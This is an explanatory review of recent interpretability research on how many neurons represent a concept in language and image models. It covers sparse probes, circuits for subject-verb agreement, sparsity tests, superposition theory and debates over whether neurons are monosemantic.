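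For the two-word phrases, between one and five neurons usually stood out, but the rest of the 50 best neurons also had high F1 scores. The probe's loss kept improving as neurons were added, until more made no difference. Loss depends on how widely positive and negative examples are separated, while F1 depends only on which side of the threshold they fall. The next layer may need a wide separation, because small overlaps between phrases can add up to errors. The model may therefore use more neurons than are needed to classify the examples.

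To study the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues varied $k$ from 256 down to 1 in all seven models. Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but the effect depended on the kind of concept. Programming languages and facts about people were more localised in larger models. The localisation of parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with size, and some of the simplest properties of the text were most localised in the smallest models.

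The researchers suggest two reasons. Larger models learn rarer concepts, some of which get their own neuron only once the model is big enough. Larger models can also replace one general neuron with several specific ones. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in computer code and for people shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons, even though each narrower concept has its own neuron. The result of a probe therefore depends on whether the researcher's labels are as specific as the model's concepts.

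Single neurons could detect a person's gender or occupation, or whether they were alive, but ablating those neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. The model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may also have encoded it.

### How many neurons control a behaviour

A different approach starts from a behaviour of the model and looks for the neurons responsible. The result is a *circuit*, a small set of units and connections that produces the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the preference should reverse if the subject is "secretary". The study used four sentence patterns, with 300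 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find each circuit and 40 more to test it.

They measured the model's preference as $m$, the *logit* of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Logits are the scores the model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Their procedure has three steps.

First, they estimate how much each neuron contributes to $m$. Ablating neurons one at a time would take far too long. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and the same neuron counts separately at each word, so even a five-word sentence gives more than two million candidates. The usual shortcut, called integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one, and averages the gradient of $m$ (how fast $m$ changes as the activation changes) along the way. Multiplying the average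 by the total change in activation gives the neuron's score. The researchers compared this with a faster method, RelP, which needs only one gradient:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ is its activation on the other member of the pair. The subscript marks a simplified copy of the model that keeps the attention weights, the normalisation scaling factors and the effect of the nonlinearity fixed at their values for this sentence.

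Most of what remains in the copy is addition and multiplication by constants, for which a single gradient is exact. But each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If $h = ab$, crediting $a$ with $a \cdot \partial h / \partial a$ and $b$ with $b \cdot \partial h / \partial b$ gives a total of $2ab$, twice the value of $h$. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

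The second step is to rank the neurons by score, keep the top $k$ as the circuit $C$, and set all the others to their average over the dataset. The last step is to check the result on the original model using two scores:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

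$M$ is the intact model, $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. This completeness is unrelated to the DCI score of the same name, and here a low value is good. Suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives a gap of 0.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it is enough to produce the behaviour and that the rest of the model cannot produce it without the circuit.

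Checking both scores addresses the problem that backups cause for single ablations. If a second group of neurons could produce the right verb without the circuit, the completeness score would stay high.

With RelP, about 200 neurons brought both scores close to perfect. Even with integrated gradients, circuits made from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from the outputs of the same MLP blocks. Switching to RelP made the neuron circuits roughly as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Activations had the same advantage in two Gemma 2 models, and again in Llama when neurons were ranked without using pairs of sentences.

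### Why activations give smaller circuits than outputs

An MLP block computes its neurons' activations $h$ and multiplies them by a matrix to get the output $W_{\text{down}}h$, which it adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this output has 4,096 coordinates. A neuron with activation $h_i$ contributes $h_i$ times the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and that column generally has non-zero values in nearly all 4,096 positions. Preserving the neuron's contribution therefore requires keeping only one number among the activations, but thousands among the output coordinates.

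Arora and colleagues attributed the difference to activations having a privileged basis, which outputs lack. They also found that the attribution scores of activations varied more and had more outliers, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The highest-scoring output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations came from throughout the model.

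Earlier studies compared learned features with MLP outputs and called those outputs neurons, although the neurons are the activations before the MLP's output matrix. Measuring outputs instead would make a behaviour that depends on a few hundred neurons appear to depend on tens of thousands.

### What the 200 neurons do

The figure of 200 covers every step from recognising the noun to choosing the verb. Arora and colleagues looked through a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about secretaries. At the subject and the word after it, they mostly found neurons in the middle layers that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they found neurons in the final layers that relate to verb forms. Some neurons appear at more than one word and are counted more than once. The number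 of neurons that represent "plural subject" at any one place in the model must therefore be well below 200.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds a smaller number, 18 neurons, for another grammatical behaviour. It uses RelP to choose a broad set of candidates, then tests them by intervention. RelP can either include or exclude a neuron's effects through later MLP blocks, which changes the ranking. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 both ways, so the circuit's small size does not depend on this choice.

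A circuit with relatively few neurons can still need many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to hold faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In their second case, the model has to work out an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons with high scores in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose 23 of these by hand because their automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The groups stand for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin".

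They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in line with the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no such effect, although it has six neurons with apparently relevant descriptions.

The researchers also tested one neuron from the group for naming capitals on all 50 questions in their dataset. Scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal level was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can affect a model's answer. But the researchers had chosen the neurons for their high scores and clear descriptions, so the result does not show how a typical concept is represented.

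Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This seems to conflict with the result for the two "Texas" neurons. The strength of the intervention may explain the difference. Multiplying an activation by −4 removes the neuron's contribution and adds four times its opposite, which may overwhelm other neurons that carry the same fact. Changing two neurons this way may therefore be enough to remove a fact from the answer even if other neurons also carry it. Shone and Dunlap also find that the many neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, so a fact spread over many neurons may still be readable.

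### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

Agreement and state capitals are narrow tasks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest activations from a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to find out how many neurons matter for predicting text in general. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). An additional shared expert processes every token.

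In each layer, the experts that the router selects have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, positive or negative, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Most of the activity in these neurons is therefore weak and has little effect, at least on average.

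*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also supports this conclusion. Keeping roughly the 50 strongest neurons preserved a model's predictions better than using *transcoders*, which are learned replacements for MLP blocks. However, the transcoders reproduced the blocks' output vectors more accurately. The weak activations therefore contribute noticeably to the output vector but have little influence on the model's predictions.

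Tigges and colleagues published their paper as a companion to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations count separately. The sparsity test covered only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested more. It used the same 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were *dense*, meaning that they have no router and use every neuron on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

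In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
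| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share can fall while the number rises because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Part of the rise comes from depth, since the models grow from 18 to 62 layers. But the average number of neurons needed per layer also grows, from about 780 to about 4,600.

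The same researchers question the 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because Tigges and colleagues kept all 512 of the shared expert's neurons on in each layer. The test therefore kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or 18%. If the shared expert's neurons are selected from the same pool as the rest, the model needs 12% to stay within the same budget. That share is still small and well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but the correction removes much of the apparent difference between the two designs.

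The router may explain some of what is left. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used k-sparse probes on twelve models and found that expert neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models do, especially when the router selects few experts. But an expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so if these are mostly numbers, its neurons will look specialised in numbers whatever they compute. inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

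### Small share, large count

A small share means that a researcher can ignore most of the model's neurons when explaining one prediction. The model may still need those neurons for other predictions, because the neurons that matter differ from token to token. A neuron for French, for example, contributes nothing to an English sentence. Removing neurons can also seriously damage abilities that ordinary text rarely requires while raising average loss only slightly.

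When many neurons contribute to a prediction, a full explanation of it is very long, and it gets longer as models grow. Nobody can read through 286,000 neurons for a single token, so explanations at this level need either automated tools or a way to group neurons, even if each neuron is clear on its own.

Neither figure shows how many neurons carry a given concept. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on a typical token. If concepts shared no neurons, that would be enough for 920 concepts per layer at five neurons each or nine at 500 each, and the sparsity tests are compatible with both.

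The counts of 286,000 neurons for a token and 200 for subject-verb agreement are also compatible. The agreement experiment measured only the preference between two verb forms, and it replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeros. Those averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The sparsity tests set neurons to zero and measure the whole prediction, so the remaining neurons have to supply everything. The agreement experiment is more informative about localisation because it isolates something close to a single concept.

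### Signs in the residual stream

The numbers so far are for neurons. In the residual stream, a concept should involve many more coordinates because the axes are nearly arbitrary. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) shows how much one can still read from individual coordinates. Its method uses only whether each coordinate is positive or negative.

To find the dimensions for a concept such as "animal", they choose 50 words that belong to it and run each through the model on its own. For dimension $d$, let $p_d^+$ be the share of these words for which the value is positive, and $p_d^-$ the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

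$$\text{Score}_d = \frac{1 + |p_d^+ - p_d^-|}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for a useless dimension and 1 for a perfect one. If a dimension is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words, it scores 0.8. All dimensions that score at least 0.75 join the concept's subset. To test a new word, the method counts how many dimensions in the subset have the sign typical of the concept. No training is involved.

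The researchers tested this on up to 175 concepts in four language models. The best single dimension for a concept had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, compared with at most about 0.65 for nearly all random sets of 50 words. The whole subset had an AUC of at least 0.998 when picking out the concept's own words from the vocabulary, and between 0.82 and 0.96 in running text, where context affects each word's meaning.

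They also searched for concepts without choosing the words in advance, by grouping words with similar sign patterns. This search gives a typical size for the subsets.

| Model | Dimensions in the stream | Median dimensions per concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 44 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 137 | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 92 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 181 | 3.5% |

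These subsets are small compared with the whole stream but much larger than the one to five neurons that stand out for a two-word phrase in an MLP layer. Their sizes depend on the method's rules for including a dimension, so they are not the smallest subsets that would work.

This method's success does not show that the stream's own axes are special, because signs work well even for a concept that is spread evenly across dimensions. In the spread code with sixteen dimensions, where each entry of $w$ is 0.5, each dimension has the right sign only 69% of the time. But a majority vote among all sixteen is right about 94% of the time, not far below the 98% of a probe that uses the exact values. Many random rotations of the stream would also leave enough weak evidence on each axis for a vote to succeed. Testing whether the original axes do better would require repeating the analysis after such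 rotations.

The method shows that the signs hold much of the information the model uses. Setting every number in the final layer to 1 or −1 according to its sign preserved between 56% and 94% of the model's accuracy at placing the next word among its top five guesses. Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced this to zero.

They also intervened while the model was running. Reversing the signs of a concept's dimensions lowered the logits of related words by an average of 5 to 22 points, while reversing random dimensions or those of an unrelated subset had no effect. The drop appeared only after they had reversed about 200 to 500 dimensions, even though a single dimension can give a useful hint that a concept is present.

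Even then, the intervention could only suppress a concept. Forcing the same dimensions towards the concept's typical signs did not make the model produce it. To find the dimensions that would, the researchers looked at the weights that turn the final vector into logits and noted which signs favour words for the concept. Ranking dimensions by this measure gave almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.11) with the ranking for detection. The dimensions of the residual stream that best reveal a concept in the input are therefore mostly different from those that make the model write about it.

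## How many concepts share one neuron, and why?

Even a concept that needs only one neuron may share it with other concepts. For example, each of the three neurons that together pick out "social security" also responds to many unrelated phrases. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a layer has more features to store than it has neurons, so the features overlap. In late 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this explanation led people to expect.

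### Five features in two dimensions

To show that superposition can happen, Elhage and colleagues built a toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

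$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The hidden vector $h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To recover a feature, the network measures how far $h$ points along that feature's direction, adds a bias $b_i$ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

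$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The researchers gave one such network five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

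Because these directions overlap, an active feature also produces a signal along the directions of the others. For directions of length 1, this *interference* is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features 144 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the network computes

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

before it adds the bias. ReLU removes the negative values at no cost. A negative bias can remove the two errors of 0.31, and slightly longer directions make up for what the bias takes away from feature 1. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to within rounding.

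Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result about linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. If all five features are equally important, storing two at right angles gives a total of 3, one for each feature left out. The pentagon gives a total of 7.5 with directions of length 1. Shortening them to the best possible length reduces the total to exactly 3, which is no lower than the total from storing only two features.

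Even with the ReLU, the pentagon fails when certain features are active together. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. The adjusted network outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all features are equally important and each is on or off independently of the others. The table compares the average squared error of the adjusted pentagon with that of a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value for the other three.

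| Chance that each feature is on | Two stored, three left out | All five at 72 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Leaving a feature out causes an error whenever that feature occurs, so for rare features the average error is roughly proportional to their frequency. The pentagon arrangement causes errors only when at least two features occur together, so its average error is roughly proportional to the square of the frequency. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rarely active.

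Larger layers can overlap far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But networks do not always use this capacity. *Toy Models of Superposition* also examines the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network can ignore either feature, or it can give them opposite directions and lose the ability to represent both at once. As sparsity and importance varied, the best arrangement changed abruptly from one of these to another. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, describes a partial regime in which the network overlaps some features and ignores others.

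### What this predicts for neurons

The toy network's hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary. But if its two dimensions were neurons, they would be polysemantic. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the five features have first coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions is roughly the number of features stored. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) divides this sum by the number of dimensions to get a baseline measure of features per dimension, which is 2.5 for a pentagon with directions of length 1.

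Superposition also predicts that the features sharing a neuron will be ones that rarely occur together, whatever they mean, because these interfere least. A list of what activates a neuron would then reveal almost nothing about its role. This prediction led many researchers to give up on individual neurons and train sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features.

The toy model shows that superposition is possible under favourable conditions. Its features are unrelated by design, and its only task is to reproduce all of them. A language model has to predict text, whose features are related in many ways. A network with too few neurons could merge related features, which would not help on the toy data. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

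Early studies of language models nevertheless seemed to confirm the prediction. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

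### Rereading the image networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misinterpreted its best-known examples. Several came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets this neuron as detecting a V shape that both share, according to a news report about the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

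Another example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, but now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. In the toy model, overlapping storage helps only because the output stage can recover each feature. If nothing recovers the car feature, superposition is a poor explanation for why the dog neurons respond to cars.

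He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the retrained network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars, which the larger versions divided among neurons for particular kinds of car. The small versions did not mix unrelated concepts, although superposition predicts that a network short of neurons would.

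This experiment tests a prediction about size, so it is more informative than a new look at two old examples. It shows that a network as small as InceptionV1 does not need polysemantic neurons to do its job. The percentages are more convincing the more strictly one judges whether a neuron is "easily interpretable", but Cammarata already believed that these neurons were.

### Neurons that grow branches

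For the neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes a different cause, *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron extends its response to something closely related to what it already detects, then extends it again from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might miss the connection through "diy" and conclude that the neuron combines two unrelated patterns.

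Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they differ on which things to expect. If the neuron gained its responses in small steps, as recursive generalization implies, its history should connect any two of them, and together they should help explain what the neuron does. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They had expanded in this way, from one response to related ones.

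For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate *pole*, because a negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's usual output. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things, and that roughly 7% do two related things. He cannot yet explain another 2 to 4%.

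These figures depend on several decisions, including how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron's strong activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so counting the weak activations gives it more related topics. The figures also depend on how the cutoff is set. If a neuron's maximum activation is 10 but it exceeds 5 on only one token in 100,000, a cutoff at half the maximum keeps only those rare strong responses, while a cutoff at the top 1% keeps a thousand times as many tokens, nearly all with weaker activations. Cammarata opposes a single standard for all neurons and warns that the overall score is only a rough guide. When he examined some sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

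Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The tools can also make a neuron's concepts seem less related than they are. One tool found "unrelated" roles for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

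### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues looked for a less subjective way to count a neuron's functions. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons activate it in a given passage and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped similar patterns of connections into *modes*. Two passages on different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in the computation for both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

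The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for the same reason that random words are easy negative examples for a probe. The description "text about Colorado" will distinguish a neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron responds to every western state.

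A harder test ablated the neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, the replacements repaired 73% of the damage that such a procedure could repair. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, though it does not rule out a second, weaker cause.

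### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Most studies judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that automated feature descriptions usually come from such inputs too, and propose also using the feature's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap apply this idea to neurons, which changes how many look polysemantic.

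A neuron's output can be simpler than the inputs that activate it, because neuron $i$ can only add to the residual stream a multiple of one fixed vector $w_i$, its column of the block's output matrix. The input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed vector that influences the model's behaviour when the context activates the neuron.

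A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by these inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the New Testament. An automated description of when it activates does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to find out what a neuron's output vector $w_i$ means. The J-lens relies on a matrix $J_\ell$, which Elie explains in *J-space, open models*. This matrix describes how the final layer responds to a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over many passages. Multiplying $J_\ell w_i$ by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits shows which words the neuron typically promotes. If the neuron's activation is negative, as it is for the "John" neuron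 when it matters, the relevant vector is $-w_i$.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one possible form of superposition, a neuron could serve both "social security" and an unrelated phrase by promoting the right continuation for each. Its output vector would then contain both continuations, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one every time it fired. The 1% figure suggests that neurons seldom work this way.

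But the count covers only concepts that the J-lens can express as words. A vector might also carry information that later layers use but that doesn't make any particular word more likely, and averaging over many passages could hide an effect that appears in only some of them. The figure is also not comparable with Cammarata's 90%, which counts poles that have one main function, not cases in which a neuron writes two things.

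A neuron can appear to represent several concepts when judged by what makes it fire but only one when judged by its output, or the reverse. The "John" neuron responds to two subjects but writes one thing. Another neuron could respond only to French text but write a vector that promotes both French words and accented names. Researchers who want to know what a text is about need to know what makes the neuron fire, since the "John" neuron would be a poor detector of religious writing because it also responds to another subject. To find out what a neuron contributes to the answer, researchers need its output vector.

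Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier studies had suggested that each layer represents concepts differently, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. If a vector for "John" means much the same wherever a neuron adds it, researchers can use one set of meanings to interpret most layers.

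### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if each MLP neuron represented only one concept, the model could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, at least for well-trained models near their full capacity. The stream has much more to compress. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

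Linsefors gives three further reasons for expecting no superposition in the neurons themselves. First, overlap in both places would create too much interference. Second, machinery to correct the errors would probably use more resources than it saved. Third, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into separate working parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If a block performs fewer distinct operations than it has neurons, the operations don't need to share neurons. This third argument depends on the method's accuracy, since any parts it missed or merged would lower the count.

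This division of labour fits the toy model. The toy network overlaps features in a compressed layer without a nonlinearity, then separates them in the ReLU that follows. In a transformer, the residual stream corresponds to the compressed layer, and the neurons correspond to the outputs that recover individual features. The toy model alone therefore gives more reason to expect superposition in the residual stream than in the neurons.

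### User studies that favour other directions

Experiments with human judges have been less favourable to neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with directions learned by sparse autoencoders and similar dictionary methods. Three online experiments with 481 participants tested whether people could recognise a common pattern in the images that most strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, and find the same pattern in new images. People did so more reliably for the learned directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

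Participants had to apply the pattern to images they had not seen. This avoids a weakness of audits by experts, who can often think of a connection after seeing the examples. The results concern which description is better, so they do not contradict the claim that most neurons are interpretable, but they count against the conclusion that researchers gain little by looking beyond neurons.

Cammarata attributes messy deep layers to older architectures that trained them badly. That could account for VGG16, but ResNet-50 is harder to explain. It has shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer to help deep networks learn, yet Colin and colleagues conclude that it has more superposition than VGG16. They found it the more interpretable of the two only when they compared learned directions. Repeating their experiment on the retrained InceptionV1 would show whether other people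 find its neurons as clear as Cammarata does.

The evidence from AlexNet is more mixed. Besides the user study that favoured principal components over neurons, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports an experiment that removed progressively more of the highest-variance components or neurons. Removing components hurt accuracy more in most layers, but the comparison is biased towards components. By definition, removing the first ten components takes away at least as much of a layer's variance as removing any ten neurons. The user study does not have this bias, but it concerns an old network, and the paper limits its advice to networks like AlexNet.

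### The choice of text

The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on the text that researchers examine. If a second job appears once in ten million tokens, a random sample of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this problem in response to Goodfire's work and recommends testing the descriptions further on other kinds of input, including invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, random words, tokens known to cause erratic behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

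Unusual inputs matter because much of the interest in interpretability comes from wanting to anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web text may fail on a deliberate attack. Goodfire's agents partly addressed this by going outside the collected data and writing text to activate neurons beyond their normal range. But the agents were looking for more of what the description predicted, and a search for exceptions might find something else.

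### One concept or several?

Part of the dispute is about where one concept ends and another begins. In the smaller versions of the retrained InceptionV1, one neuron responds to every kind of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for particular kinds. Elhage and colleagues offer three possible definitions of a feature, and the one they had in mind is a property that reliably gets its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. By that definition, the small network's car neuron holds several features. Cammarata counts "car" as one broad concept, so the two counts can differ even without any disagreement about the neuron's activations.

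The *Titanic* neuron raises the same problem. How we define categories determines whether steamships belong to its main function or form a second one, and whether equivalent idioms in different languages count as one thing. Tigges and colleagues avoid some of these judgements by grouping passages by the neurons involved, but they still have to decide how similar two patterns must be to form a single mode. For the "John" neuron, nobody disputes the subjects in the input or the effects on the output, but the number of concepts depends on which of them we count.

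Other disagreements do not depend on which definition is chosen. Superposition predicts that the things sharing a neuron are no more closely related than things drawn from different neurons, and recursive generalization predicts that they are. People can find links between almost any two topics, so a fair test would mix real groups of responses with groups assembled from different neurons and ask judges to rate how closely related each group is without knowing which kind it is. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% estimate but has not yet published the results. It is also a factual question whether ordinary participants find neurons or learned directions clearer in recent networks, and whether the descriptions remain accurate on strange text.

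Some critics question the claimed benefits of clean neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That could be true even if every neuron had exactly one job, because a list of those jobs leaves out how the neurons work together. Even the circuit for subject-verb agreement depends on a great many connections.

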